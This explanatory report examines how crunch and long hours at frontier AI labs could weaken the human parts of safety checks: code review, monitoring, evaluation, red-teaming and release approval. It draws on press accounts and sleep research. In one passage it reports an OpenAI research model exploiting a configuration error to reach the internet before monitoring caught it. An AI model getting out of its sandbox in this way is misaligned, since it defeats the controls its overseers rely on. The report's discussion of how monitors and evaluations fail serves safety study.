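# Crunch periods and hardcore work culture at AI labs as a source of safety risk

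## What crunch is and which safety checks depend on people

Crunch is a period of heavy overtime, whether managers order it or colleagues merely expect it. The term is most familiar from video games. *Video Game Development in a Rush* (2019) describes crunch in that industry as an extreme workload that can last several weeks and typically comes before a final release. According to the same paper, Edholm and colleagues interviewed developers at four game studios and found that unrealistic schedules and growing feature lists caused crunch, while developers' passion for the work helped make it possible. AI companies use the word "sprint" for an intense push of days or weeks towards a release. Staff at several frontier AI developers (the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models) have reported sprints of 70 or more hours a week.

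Long hours during crunch could harm people beyond those who work them if they make AI systems less safe. This is plausible because many of the checks that keep a faulty model from reaching users depend on someone paying attention, whether an engineer reading a colleague's code or a manager deciding if the tests were good enough. The size of the effect is much less clear. Most of the careful measurement of tired or hurried workers comes from hospitals, aviation and psychology laboratories, none of which closely resembles an AI lab.

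### Fatigue, time pressure and workload

People who complain about crunch usually mean several things at once, including fatigue, time pressure and workload. Fatigue is a reduced mental or physical capacity. *Cabin Crew Fatigue Management*, a page from ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, lists its causes as lost sleep, being awake for a long time, the time of day on the body's clock, and workload. Time pressure means having less time for a task than it takes to do it properly, whether or not the person is tired. *Time Pressure in Software Engineering* (2019), a systematic review, connects it to the speed-accuracy trade-off (people who work faster tend to make more mistakes) and to the Yerkes-Dodson law, according to which moderate pressure improves performance and heavy pressure worsens it. Workload is the amount of work one person has to do in a given time.

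Suppose a tester needs a week to check properly whether a new model would help an amateur make a biological weapon. If she is rested but has only two days, she will do good work on the tests she gets to and leave the rest undone. An honest report will list the tests she didn't run, so readers can see the gap.

Even with two weeks for testing, a tester who has slept too little for a month can run every test and still miss a grading error. In the four-hundredth transcript, the log of what the model wrote and did, she might scroll past a usable answer that the automatic grader marked as a refusal. Her report would look complete despite the missed error.

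She could also be well rested and still have the two weeks, but be given ten models at once. Then she has to choose which ones to examine closely, and she spends her days switching between ten sets of settings and results she only half remembers.

These conditions overlap. Testing ten models in a fortnight leaves one working day for each, and a few months at that pace would also exhaust testers. It helps to distinguish the conditions because their remedies differ: a tired tester needs sleep, a hurried one needs a later launch, and an overloaded one needs more colleagues. A remedy for one condition can also make another worse, as some American hospitals found when they removed 24-hour shifts for resident physicians, who are doctors in training. In an early trial at a single hospital, which held each doctor's workload constant, residents made fewer errors without the long shifts. In a later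 trial at several children's hospitals, each hospital arranged its own staffing, and errors rose on the shorter shifts. The investigators traced the increase to the number of patients per doctor, according to Brigham and Women's Hospital's *Randomized trial of shorter work shifts traces error rates to high numbers*.

### From training to release

OpenAI has published a good deal about how its models get from training to the public, so its procedures serve as an example here. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides the process into research, internal deployment (use by the company's own employees) and external deployment. A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each move to the next stage, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

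Safety checks depend first on the people who write and review code. Engineers are responsible for the software behind training runs, tests and sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments that restrict what a model can reach. In code review, someone other than the author checks a change for defects before it takes effect. A defect in the training code may teach a model the wrong behavior. A defect in the testing code can be worse, because a script that counts crashed runs as passes will keep producing falsely good results at every later stage. Configuration errors pose a similar risk. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026 after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The report does not link the error to tired or hurried staff. Monitoring software, a later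 safeguard, detected the breach.

Monitoring relies on both automated systems and people. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes detectors that inspect a model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. When there is a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can conclusively establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

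On paper, that rule guards against hesitation, because doubt leads to a pause. It guards less well against a quick wrong answer. Someone paged at four in the morning, after nine false alarms that week, could make the dangerous mistake of assuming this is another one. According to EconoTimes' summary, by November the system automatically paused the work whenever a frontier research model reached the internet, which takes that decision away from whoever is on call.

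Pre-release evaluation tests a model's dangerous abilities, its behaviour and its safeguards. Much of this can run automatically, but people still have to work out what the scores mean. An evaluator can read transcripts to tell whether a model failed a task because it lacked the skill or because a tool broke halfway. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* treats a one-time attempt to draw out a model's abilities as a lower bound on what the model can do. An evaluator who stops early or overlooks the broken tool will therefore tend to make a dangerous model look safe.

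OpenAI supplements its automated tests with red-teaming, in which human experts deliberately try to make a model or its safeguards fail. Red-teaming depends on inventiveness and persistence, and it has no natural end, so the team stops when it runs out of ideas or time.

Someone who notices something odd must then decide to report it. OpenAI lists employee escalation among the ways it learns of potential safety incidents, along with automated monitoring and user reports. Raising a doubt is harder just before a launch than in a quiet week, because it may hold up everyone else.

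The last check is approval. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees those decisions. Deciding whether a model has crossed a danger threshold is partly what OpenAI calls a "holistic judgment", so the decision to approve a release can hardly be better than the transcripts, red-team notes and warnings that reach the approvers. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, proposes structured safety documentation as a condition for continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Good documents would help the approvers, but people would have to write and read them, quite possibly in the same busy weeks.

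### Layered defences and a shared weakness

None of these checks has to be perfect, because others can catch what it misses. The best-known account of such layered defences comes from James Reason, a psychologist at the University of Manchester. In *Human error* (2000), he compared each defence to a slice of Swiss cheese whose holes keep opening, closing and moving. A hole in one slice usually does no harm, but an accident happens when the holes in many slices briefly line up and let a hazard through.

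Reason attributed the holes to active failures and latent conditions. Active failures are the slips, mistakes and rule-breaking of people in direct contact with the system, such as the operators who switched off successive safety systems at Chernobyl. Latent conditions come from earlier decisions by designers and managers, and they can lie dormant for years. Some leave lasting weaknesses in the defences, such as an unreliable alarm. Others create working conditions that provoke errors, and Reason's examples include time pressure, understaffing and fatigue.

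In Reason's terms, a launch date that staff can meet only by crunching is a latent condition, and a tester scrolling past the bad answer is an active failure. Blaming the tester does not change the schedule for whoever does the job next. Reason advised organisations to focus on latent conditions, which managers can find and fix before anything goes wrong.

Layers of safety checks multiply protection only if they fail independently. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) consider ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent and an accident requires all ten, its probability is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. If the techniques always fail together, the probability is one in ten. Dung and Mai were writing about technical methods for making AI systems behave, but the same arithmetic applies to any set of checks, including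 those that depend on staff.

A tired workforce falls somewhere between those extremes. Suppose, with invented figures, that three people check for a defect independently. If each misses it 10% of the time in an ordinary week, 0.1³ of defects, or 1 in 1,000, get past all three. If each misses it 30% of the time in a crunch week, 0.3³, or 27 in 1,000, get through. Tripling each person's miss rate multiplies the escaped defects by 27.

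If one week in five is a crunch week and defects arrive evenly through the year, the overall escape rate is 0.8 × 0.001 + 0.2 × 0.027 = 0.0062, or about 6 in 1,000, and 87% of the escapes happen in crunch weeks. An auditor who knew only each person's average miss rate over the year, 14%, and assumed the misses were independent would predict 0.14³, or fewer than 3 in 1,000. Each check would look tolerable on its own, but the company would let through more than twice as many defects as the auditor predicted.

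Some safety researchers suspect that the Swiss cheese metaphor hides this sort of problem. The holes are usually described as opening and closing at random, as in *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) argues that the model assumes random failure and places it among older ideas that safety science has moved beyond. That criticism seems fair to the popular diagram but less fair to Reason, who wrote in the same article that mishaps are far from random and tend to fall into recurrent patterns.

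Some safety checks do not depend on how tired the staff are. Fatigue does not affect an automatic pause, and outside assessors keep their own hours. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as organisations that will independently evaluate the company's models, safeguards and monitoring. A developer can still give outside assessors too little time, so they may face the same deadline pressure as staff even if they are not as tired.

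Handing the human checks to AI has a different drawback. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that when models write, defend and test software, a model that is disposed not to detect a flaw is also disposed not to test for it. A company that replaces its tired reviewers with AI may therefore be exchanging their shared fatigue for blind spots shared across the AI checks.

### The causal chain and the evidence for it

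The claim that crunch makes AI systems less safe needs four things to be true:

1. Pressure to launch leaves staff fatigued, overloaded or short of time.
2. People in that position make errors or skip checks that they would otherwise have got right.
3. Those errors and omissions leave a defect in a model, in its safeguards or in the tests.
4. Later safeguards fail to catch the defect before it does harm.

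Burnout can lead to the same outcome more slowly, as experienced safety staff leave and the people who remain take on more of the work. But any of these steps may not lead to the next, and pressure alone evidently does not have to end in an accident. Reason describes aircraft carriers, air traffic control centres and nuclear power plants that did exacting work under considerable time pressure, with few incidents and almost no catastrophic failures over several years.

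Staff testimony is mainly evidence about the start of the chain, hours and fatigue, since people know roughly how long they worked and how they felt. It can also identify causes that a timesheet would miss. The paramedics in *Human errors in emergency medical services* described overload and low energy at night as separate sources of error. They also said that a tired crew may ask a doctor to approve leaving a patient at home without a sufficient interview, which is a skipped check.

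Workers are less reliable sources on their own mistakes, some of which they never notice. When the same people report both their hours and their errors, as the interns did in *Impact of Extended-Duration Shifts on Medical Errors, Adverse Events, and Attentional Failures*, their opinion of the hours may bias their count of the errors. Staff who talk to reporters about an AI lab are also a self-selected group.

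Experiments are best at showing whether fatigue or haste causes errors, because researchers can keep some people awake, or cut their time, and compare them with others. But laboratory tasks differ from the work in which real defects occur. *Delinking resident duty hours from patient safety* reports that most of the evidence against long duty hours for doctors comes from laboratory studies of sleep loss, and it warns against treating intermediate outcomes, such as potential errors, as if they were harm to patients. It also describes a meta-analysis of 60 studies in which sleep loss affected resident physicians less than other people. The size of an effect in one group may therefore not hold for another, and reaction-time scores can't be assumed to predict how many lines of code someone will miss.

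Field trials are closer to real work, but their results are harder to interpret because a change in hours also changes staffing and handovers, as happened at the children's hospitals. *The impact of shortening shifts of physicians during their residency on patients*, a systematic review, includes randomised trials with mixed results for doctors. One found fewer lapses of attention on shorter shifts, while others found no difference in fatigue or alertness. An AI company could run a fairly cheap trial by planting known defects in code and transcripts and counting how many its reviewers catch in sprint weeks and in ordinary ones. This would test the reviewers but not the later safeguards.

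Only incident reports regularly cover cases where a defect got past every check. *Preventing slips, overruns, and cancellations* notes that investigations have found similar causes behind accidents in different industries, which gives some justification for drawing on evidence from aviation or medicine. But investigators start from a failure and do not see the sprints that ended well, so a report can establish that staff worked long hours before an accident without showing that the hours made it more likely. Reason wanted organisations to study near misses too, because otherwise they learn the limits of safe operation only by having accidents. At AI companies, much of that record is internal. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI's employees can flag a safety incident for possible public disclosure, and that disagreements about disclosing it go to the company's own Safety Advisory Group.

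## Reported working hours and launch sprints at AI developers

No frontier AI developer appears to publish how many hours its staff work, so outsiders rely on press interviews, leaked memos and employees' own posts. These sources are consistent enough to suggest that people at several labs have probably worked sprints of 70 to 90 hours a week. They don't reliably show how many people did so, how often, or whether any of them were responsible for safety.

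Staff at AI labs have described 90-hour weeks and 36-hour shifts. A 90-hour week means nearly 13 hours of work every day, or 15 hours a day with one day off. Working all seven days leaves about 11 hours a day for everything else, so someone with a short commute and no children could still sleep eight hours a night, but a 36-hour shift leaves no time for sleep.

### xAI

Toby Pohlen, a founding member of Elon Musk's company xAI who left in February 2026, has given the most detailed account of a sprint there. A few weeks after leaving, he described the first launch of Grok, xAI's chatbot, in a post that Business Insider's *xAI founding member describes 'grind' to get first Grok model out* (2026) retells. At 1:30 a.m. on 3 November 2023, Musk texted the company's group chat that they would need to go "extremely hardcore" for 36 hours. xAI had only a "somewhat fine-tuned base model and a half-baked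 UI". The staff split up the tasks and worked with, as Pohlen remembered it, "no drugs, not even caffeine, just pure adrenaline". By the following evening, the company had announced Grok.

He told this as a success story, and he still considers a hardcore engineering culture one of the best ways to speed up progress, provided people "grind with purpose". He wrote "Never grind to show off" and warned against confusing pain with progress. Sleeping for more than eight hours was among the things he looked forward to on leaving.

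Pohlen's account is good evidence that the push happened and that Musk called it at very short notice. It is weaker evidence about the quality of the work, because Pohlen is a founder recalling, more than two years later, a launch he is proud of. His distinction between purposeful and performative overwork is sensible advice for managers, but it makes little difference to fatigue, since an engineer who has been awake for 36 hours is short of sleep whatever the reason.

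Other xAI employees have posted about single long shifts. On 28 November 2025 Parsa Tajik, a member of the technical staff, wrote that he had left the office after about 36 hours without sleep. Telecomlive's *Indian-origin xAI leader defends 36-hour shift claim at Elon Musk’s AI startup* (2025) quotes him as adding, "Although I was dead, I was also super energised". According to Notebookcheck's *xAI employee works 36 hours without sleep, higher-ups mock work-life balance*, Ayush Jaiswal, a former head of growth at the data company Scale AI, replied that work-life balance was a great concept, which he recommended to competitors, and Musk responded with a laughing emoji.

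In March 2026 Giri Kuncoro, an infrastructure engineer at xAI, posted that he had closed his laptop at 5:30 a.m. after 19 hours of work and had "never felt more alive". *Engineer Describes 19-Hour Workday at Elon Musk's xAI in Viral Post* (Bhattacharya, 2026) dates another of his posts, about still being in the office at 9 p.m. on his first day, to 13 January, although Business Today's *‘Never felt more alive’* (2026) treats it as a follow-up to the March post. He was also looking forward to a Saturday hackathon in his first week. However, Kuncoro called the 19-hour day his longest at xAI so far, so his other days there had been shorter, and people seldom post about ordinary workdays.

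Reports of people sleeping at the office come from similar sources. Business Insider mentions popular memes about xAI employees in tents. Shortly before leaving xAI in January 2026, the engineer Sulaiman Ghori said on a podcast that colleagues slept in pods or bunk beds and chased "impossible" deadlines, according to eWeek's *Elon Musk’s xAI Is Testing ‘Employees’ That Aren’t Human* (2026). In one story, Musk offered an engineer a Cybertruck, Tesla's pickup truck, for getting a training run going within 24 hours, and the engineer won it. Beds at work are ambiguous evidence because they let tired people sleep sooner but also make it easier not to go home.

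Ghori mentioned a project that one engineer led alongside about 20 AI agents. Supervising 20 agents could be a heavy workload even in a 40-hour week, and counting hours would not measure that workload.

The articles include no formal statement from xAI about its hours. Musk's remarks on long hours are mixed. In July 2025 he posted that he was back to working seven days a week and sleeping in the office when his young children were away. But in a 2018 interview about a difficult period at Tesla, cited by Business Today, he said, "People should not work this hard."

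### OpenAI and Anthropic

The BBC's investigation of August 2026 is the most substantial report on working hours at OpenAI and Anthropic. TechSpot's *Workers at OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta say AI is making their jobs* (2026) summarises its interviews with current and former staff. Some employees of the two companies said that major development pushes could last for weeks and involve more than 90 hours of work a week. A former technical employee of OpenAI, who left in 2025, reported working at least 70 hours in most weeks. This person described regular "crisis meetings", weekend work, some of it to "catch up or make sure things aren't broken", and "super cut-throat" performance reviews that could end in sudden layoffs. OpenAI and Anthropic did not respond to the BBC.

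Other outlets repeat these figures with small differences. Asia Business Daily's *AI Is Said to Boost Work Efficiency* reports that sprints sometimes lasted several weeks and that some employees worked more than 90 hours in a week. The wording doesn't make clear whether anyone worked 90-hour weeks for several weeks in a row, which would be far more tiring than a single one. Dellinger (2026), in *If AI Helps People Work Less, Why Are AI Lab Employees Working So Much?*, gives 50 to 60 hours as the standard week at OpenAI, but TechSpot and Asia Business Daily both attribute that range to the AI startup where the former OpenAI employee now works. If they are right, the BBC's figure for an ordinary week at OpenAI is 70 hours or more, based on one person's memory.

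In September 2024, when several leaders left OpenAI, its chief executive, Sam Altman, called jobs there "relentless" and "all-consuming", Fortune (2024) reported. Futurism, citing insiders who spoke to Wired, reported that employees there often worked up to 80 hours a week. In mid-2025 the company gave its staff a week off, though Firstpost reported that executives were to keep working.

OpenAI said its week-long break was for staff to "recharge". Gizmodo saw it as a retreat in a war for talent, because Meta had just hired several of OpenAI's researchers with very large offers. Both explanations could be true, since tired people are easier to hire away. The break is useful evidence because it was something the company did and doesn't depend on what anonymous staff told reporters. It doesn't show how widespread 80-hour weeks were or whether the schedule changed afterwards.

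In a July 2025 essay, Calvin French-Owen, an experienced engineer who had joined OpenAI in May 2024 and had recently left, described the sprint to launch Codex, the company's coding agent. The team went from the first line of code to a public launch in seven weeks. French-Owen called the sprint "probably the hardest I've worked in nearly a decade", in a passage that Gizmodo quotes. He was up until 11 or midnight most nights, woke to a newborn at 5:30, headed to the office at 7, and worked most weekends.

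He gave no weekly total, but his schedule left five and a half to six and a half hours for sleep on most nights, minus any time he was up with the baby. This is more informative than a round number of working hours because it also shows how much time he had to sleep. It is hard to blame fatigue on work alone in a case like this, because a parent of a newborn would probably be tired even on a 40-hour week. But a sprint also takes away the chance to catch up on sleep.

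OpenAI's "code red" of December 2025 is a less clear example of long working hours. Altman declared it after Google released Gemini 3 Pro, which beat OpenAI's best model on a number of benchmarks. He delayed several projects to put more staff and computing power into ChatGPT. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, less than a month after GPT-5.1. Reporters had heard before the launch that OpenAI had moved the release up from later in December because of competition.

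Fidji Simo, then OpenAI's chief executive of applications, denied that the code red had set GPT-5.2's release date. She told reporters that it "helps with the release of this model", but that the company had been building the model for many months. OpenAI executives also said that selected customers had been testing it for several weeks. *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind* (Kahn, 2025) points out that this would mean the model was complete before the code red. But some employees reportedly asked for a later release so that they could improve the model further, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI fires back at Google with GPT-5.2 after ‘code red’ memo* (2025).

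These accounts may be compatible, because a company can spend many months building a model and still bring the launch forward by a week or two when a rival does well. Simo gives strong evidence of when the model was built but weaker evidence of how OpenAI chose the launch date. She also said that the company releases models only when it is confident that staff have followed the safety protocols. Nobody quoted in these reports says how long people worked during the code red. An order to drop lower-priority tasks might even reduce someone's workload, if they don't have to make up the work later.

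Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said the company had declared code reds before, when it wanted a "focusing effort on one particular topic", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025). Some of the "crisis meetings" that the BBC's source remembered may have taken place during such code reds, but no source links the two.

There is less detail about Anthropic. The BBC's figure of 90 hours covers both companies together, and the former employee who worked 70-hour weeks was at OpenAI. PYMNTS's *100-Hour Workweeks Become the Norm for AI Teams* summarises an October 2025 Wall Street Journal report that described weeks of 80 to 100 hours at America's large AI companies. The report quoted Josh Batson, a research scientist at Anthropic, who said, "We're basically trying to speedrun 20 years of scientific progress in two years." Batson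 was talking about the pace of discovery, and PYMNTS attributes no specific hours to him.

### Google and Meta

Google's best-known figure is lower. In 2025 co-founder Sergey Brin told staff in its AI unit that "60 hours a week is the sweet spot of productivity". *The Pulse #142* (Orosz, 2025) lists the remark among examples of long hours in the AI industry. Sixty hours is 12 hours a day from Monday to Friday, or 10 hours a day over six days. Brin's memo was advice, not evidence that the average Google researcher worked those hours, but advice from a founder can easily become an expectation. Taken literally, the remark is also an argument against the longest sprints, because people who work 90 hours a week would be well past the most productive point.

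Madhavi Sewak, a researcher at Google DeepMind, told the Wall Street Journal, "Everyone is working all the time, it's extremely intense", and said there seemed to be no "natural stopping point".

The BBC also spoke to Amin Shali, who left Google in May 2026. According to TechSpot, he said that Google had moved processors and memory to AI projects, that internal engineering systems failed more often, and that engineers often had to work through the night to deal with the problems. Shali said his sleep and health had improved since he left. His account suggests that an AI race can cause crunch even in teams that don't build AI models. A Google spokesperson declined to comment.

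Complaints at Meta have mainly been about compulsory reassignment to AI teams. A current and a former employee told the BBC that colleagues described people moved onto these teams at short notice as "drafted". "You can't say no – or if you do, you have to quit", the former employee said. Workers also described late nights, weekend work and feeling on call even when they weren't working, though TechSpot does not report their weekly hours. Meta has reportedly softened its approach to reassignment, and its spokesperson declined to comment.

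The BBC's interviews followed an open revolt at Meta. *Inside the revolt at Meta's Applied AI unit* (Stan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 an employee hijacked a livestream for thousands of staff and insulted an executive. The unit had 6,500 people, including engineers whom Meta had drafted to label data, and some staff called it "the gulag". Meta's chief technology officer called the reorganisation "atrocious". Hours alone are a crude measure of strain, because an employee who resents the task may tire of a 50-hour week sooner than French-Owen tired of working on Codex.

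When Meta cut 600 jobs from its AI division in October 2025, its chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote in a memo that each remaining person would be "more load-bearing", according to an Axios report cited by PYMNTS. Wang meant this as a benefit, since smaller teams need fewer conversations to reach a decision. The cuts could also leave fewer people free to check each other's work.

### The 996 schedule

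In China's technology industry, "996" means working from 9 a.m. to 9 p.m. six days a week, or 72 hours including breaks. Orosz writes that this schedule was common at Chinese technology companies until an official ban in 2021. Some American AI startups have since adopted it, Nolan (2025) reports in *Some Silicon Valley AI startups are asking employees to adopt China’s outlawed*. The example Orosz discusses at most length is Cognition, the maker of a coding agent, which expects more than 80 hours a week. These reports don't establish how many hours staff at Chinese AI developers such as DeepSeek or Moonshot work today. The ban may have changed their hours, or the companies may just have stopped advertising them.

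### Occasional sprints and permanent long hours

Some of these reports describe temporary sprints, such as the first Grok push, which lasted a day and a half, and the Codex sprint, which lasted seven weeks. Others describe an ongoing routine, with 70 hours of work in most weeks at OpenAI and work with no natural stopping point at Google DeepMind. The difference matters for safety because people can recover after a sprint, and a company that knows when one is coming can schedule its riskiest decisions for another time.

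Suppose an engineer works 50 hours a week for 40 weeks of the year and 90 hours a week for the other 12. She averages about 59 hours, slightly below Brin's sweet spot. In a survey that asked only for average hours, a colleague who works 70 hours every week would rank as more overworked. Average hours would not show the 12 weeks in which the engineer is most likely to be exhausted. If those weeks come before launches, they are also when there is the least time to catch her mistakes.

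Launch sprints can merge into sustained long hours when releases come close together. OpenAI released GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 less than a month apart. If the same people had needed to sprint for several weeks for each release, they would have had almost no ordinary weeks in between. Large companies can avoid this by giving successive releases to different teams, but it isn't clear from the reports how far OpenAI did so. Orosz worries that schedules meant to last a few months could stay in place for years, because the founders who set them believe that whoever builds human-level AI first will win the whole market.

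OpenAI has encouraged other companies to try four-day weeks on the grounds that AI tools could shorten the working week, but the former employee told the BBC that OpenAI had not tried one itself during their time there. Dellinger cites Harvard Business School research that found employees who work faster with AI tend to take on more tasks and work longer hours. That research covered workers more generally, so it is only indirect evidence about the labs.

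### How far to trust the reports

There is less evidence on this subject than the number of articles suggests, because most of the figures for the large labs come from three investigations by Wired (mid-2025), the Wall Street Journal (October 2025) and the BBC (August 2026). Futurism and Firstpost, for example, both repeat Wired's figure of 80-hour weeks at OpenAI. The figures also tend to rise as they are repeated. PYMNTS reports a range of 80 to 100 hours, but its headline presents 100 as the norm. Axios' *Overwork is so back* (2025) cites the same investigation for its claim that top researchers work 100-hour weeks.

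The published figures probably overstate the typical week. They come from two groups who may have had reason to exaggerate. People who spoke to reporters anonymously or after leaving may have had grievances. People who posted on X under their own names were often showing off, and they had good reason to at a company whose owner admires long hours. Engineers who work ordinary hours are unlikely to be in either group, and reporters looking for a story about overwork have little reason to seek them out.

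These accounts are still hard to dismiss. Critics and enthusiasts of the long hours describe similar schedules. French-Owen gave a detailed schedule under his own name in a largely admiring essay. The companies have far better information and have had several chances to offer lower numbers, but they have mostly declined to comment, which does not confirm the accounts.

None of these reports draws on a representative survey of staff at a frontier developer. The closest to an independent measurement is corporate card data from Ramp, a payments company, which Axios cites. Ramp recorded a jump in weekend takeout orders in San Francisco in 2025, which suggests that more people were working on Saturdays. But the data cover workers across the city, not just those at AI labs, and orders could also have jumped because companies started paying for weekend meals, without anyone working longer. A lab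 could provide much better evidence by publishing the distribution of weekly hours from its building-access records, with sprint weeks shown separately, although those records would miss work done at home.

Many people who work these hours say they like them. Staff repeatedly told the Wall Street Journal that they worked long hours by choice, though many also said the pace had worn them down and kept them from family and friends. "You don't want to let ideas go unexplored", Sewak said. French-Owen wrote that he was not sure he had ever worked on something so impactful, according to Entrepreneur's *Here’s What It’s Like to Work at OpenAI*. A retired software engineer told Orosz that her generation had worked in much the same way on computers in the 1970s, even eating burgers at seven in the morning after working all night on a system crash.

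Money also makes people more willing to work long hours. Orosz reckons that most people would accept 80-hour weeks for one to three years if they could leave with $10 million. Companies such as Cognition warn applicants about the hours, so those who join expect to cope. All this counts against the idea that AI staff work long hours unwillingly, at least outside Meta, but it is much weaker evidence that they work safely. Tajik felt dead and energised at the same time, and neither feeling shows whether he could still have spotted a bug.

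### The hours of safety teams

None of these reports gives weekly hours for a safety team. Evaluators and red-teamers might work quite different hours from the product staff whom reporters usually quote, though the missing data matter less for safeguards that ordinary engineers build. Entrepreneur lists eight engineers, four researchers, two designers, two people in marketing and sales, and a project manager on the Codex team. Nobody on the list has a safety title, but safety staff elsewhere in OpenAI may have worked on the launch.

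The closest thing to an account of a safety team in a sprint is the reporting on GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched in May 2024. The company's preparedness team, which tests models for catastrophic risks, knew that it would have little time. An OpenAI representative said in a Washington Post report, reprinted by the Sun Journal, that the team began "dry runs" and scheduled human evaluators in several cities a few weeks before the launch. The company denied cutting corners but acknowledged that the launch had been "stressful" for employees, according to Futurism's *We basically failed at the process*. Neither article says how many hours the team worked.

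The representative explained why evaluators might face the worst of a sprint. The plan was to have "all systems go the moment we have the model", so the final tests could not start until others had finished their work. If a model arrives three days late and the launch date does not change, the evaluators must either lose three days of testing or make up the time at night.

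## How long hours and lost sleep affect attention and judgement

People who make up the time at night lose sleep. Scientists have measured the effect of lost sleep on attention in dozens of experiments, but they know less about its effect on complicated work.

### Sleep pressure and the body clock

Alertness depends mainly on sleep pressure, which builds up while a person is awake and falls during sleep, and on the body clock, which promotes wakefulness in the afternoon and evening but not at night or in the early morning. Borbély (2022), in *The two-process model of sleep regulation*, traces this two-process account back more than four decades to experiments on animals. Dijk (2026), in *Human data at odds and in confirmation of the two-process model*, reviews 40 years of experiments on people, with results that both support and contradict the model.

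Together, the two processes explain why people who stay up all night do worst the next morning and then partly recover in the afternoon without sleeping, when the body clock raises their alertness again. An engineer who feels fine at 4 p.m. after an all-nighter could easily mistake this for real recovery and stay another evening. Giri Kuncoro's 19-hour day at xAI ended at 5:30 a.m., near the low point of the body clock's cycle.

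Researchers usually measure alertness with the psychomotor vigilance test. For ten minutes, a signal appears at random intervals of 2 to 10 seconds, and the person presses a button as fast as possible each time. A response slower than half a second counts as a lapse of attention. Practice does not improve scores, and rested people score similarly, so day-to-day changes mostly reflect sleep.

When people are tired, all their responses on this ten-minute test get a little slower, and a few get much slower. A code reviewer in that state might read 20 lines properly and take in nothing of the next one. Performance also declines during the test, and it declines faster after lost sleep. A short break reverses much of this decline, but people need sleep to recover from lost sleep.

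### Two weeks of short nights

Weeks of short nights are probably more common at AI labs than 36-hour shifts. In the best-known experiment on this kind of sleep loss, Van Dongen and colleagues (2003) studied 48 healthy adults aged 21 to 38 who lived under laboratory supervision. They randomly assigned volunteers to spend 4, 6 or 8 hours a night in bed for 14 nights, and kept others awake for three nights in a row. In the 4-hour and 6-hour groups, performance on every mental task got worse over the two weeks, and the decline was larger in the 4-hour group.

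The volunteers were largely unaware that their performance was declining. Their ratings of their own sleepiness rose at first but then hardly changed while their scores kept falling, and the 4-hour group did not feel significantly sleepier than the 6-hour group. Staff who say they have got used to a sprint may therefore be describing their feelings accurately while misjudging how well they are working.

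The experiment's summary equates six hours or less with up to two nights of total sleep loss, which makes six hours sound worse than it was. After 14 nights, the 6-hour group had about as many lapses as people who had missed one night, and only the 4-hour group reached the level of two missed nights, according to soon.works' *What Do Two Weeks of Six-Hour Nights Do to Performance?*

A formula from the same experiment gives similar results. Lapses rose almost in proportion to the total time people had spent awake beyond 15.84 hours a day. Someone awake for 18 hours a day exceeds that limit by 2.16 hours daily, or about 30 hours over 14 days. At 20 hours a day, the total is about 58 hours. A person who misses one night's sleep and stays up until the following evening has been awake for about 40 hours, which is about 24 hours over the limit. A second sleepless night raises the excess to about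 48 hours.

Calvin French-Owen's nights during the Codex sprint at OpenAI were about as short as the 6-hour group's, but his sprint lasted seven weeks. The formula can't be trusted over that long a period, because the experiment stopped after two weeks and other results conflict on whether the decline continues. In a similar experiment with 3, 5, 7 or 9 hours in bed, the performance of people on 5 or 7 hours declined and then levelled off. It stayed at the lower level even after they began sleeping longer again.

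The difference between short nights and very short ones may matter more in longer sprints. *Predicting vigilance vulnerability during 1 and 2 weeks of sleep restriction* compared sleep restricted to 5 hours a night with sleep restricted to 6.5 hours. Lapses in attention increased at the same rate in both groups during the first week. In the second week, the rate more than doubled in the 5-hour group but stayed about the same in the 6.5-hour group.

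Recovery from lost sleep can also be slow outside the laboratory. *Need for Sleep* (Fucci, Scanniello and colleagues, 2018) describes a study that matched sleep data from the wearable devices of more than 31,000 Microsoft users with how fast they typed and clicked in a search engine. A night of less than six hours slowed people's reactions by up to 4%, and after two such nights in a row they took up to six days to recover fully. Nobody in an office would notice a 4% slowdown, but if six days is about right, a free weekend after a launch is too short for a full recovery.

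Some people consistently cope with lost sleep much better than others, and a study of twins suggests that the trait is partly inherited. Companies known for long hours may well attract and keep people who have it. This is only a limited safeguard, because the people whose attention holds up best don't necessarily feel the least sleepy or do best on other mental tasks.

### Long wakefulness and alcohol

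Dawson and Reid (1997) compared fatigue with drinking in *Fatigue, alcohol and performance impairment* and concluded that even moderate fatigue impaired performance more than alcohol at the legal limit. In a similar Australian experiment, people did about as badly on most tests after 17 to 19 hours awake as they did with a blood alcohol level of 0.05%. They reached that level of impairment between about 10:30 p.m. and just after midnight.

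On most days of the Codex sprint, French-Owen was awake for 17.5 to 18.5 hours. If he worked until he went to bed, he was roughly as impaired at the end of those days as someone at the drink-drive limit in many countries.

The comparison between tiredness and drunkenness is more useful for deciding whether an engineer should drive home than whether she should review code. It is based on scores from tests that mainly measure speed and coordination. A drunk person and a tired person can get the same score even though the drunk person may also be reckless and the tired one merely slow.

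### Programming after a night without sleep

Fucci and colleagues' own experiment is much closer to lab work. They asked 45 final-year computer science students at an Italian university to write a program that translates English into Pig Latin, a children's word game. Twenty-three had stayed up the night before, and 22 had slept normally. Everyone started at 9 a.m. and had 90 minutes. The researchers ran each program through 13 checks that the students had not seen.

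On average, the rested students' programs passed 29% of the 13 checks, and the sleepless students' programs passed 14%. The 14% excludes eight students who said they had stayed up but whose vigilance scores cast doubt on this. Including them raises the figure to 15%.

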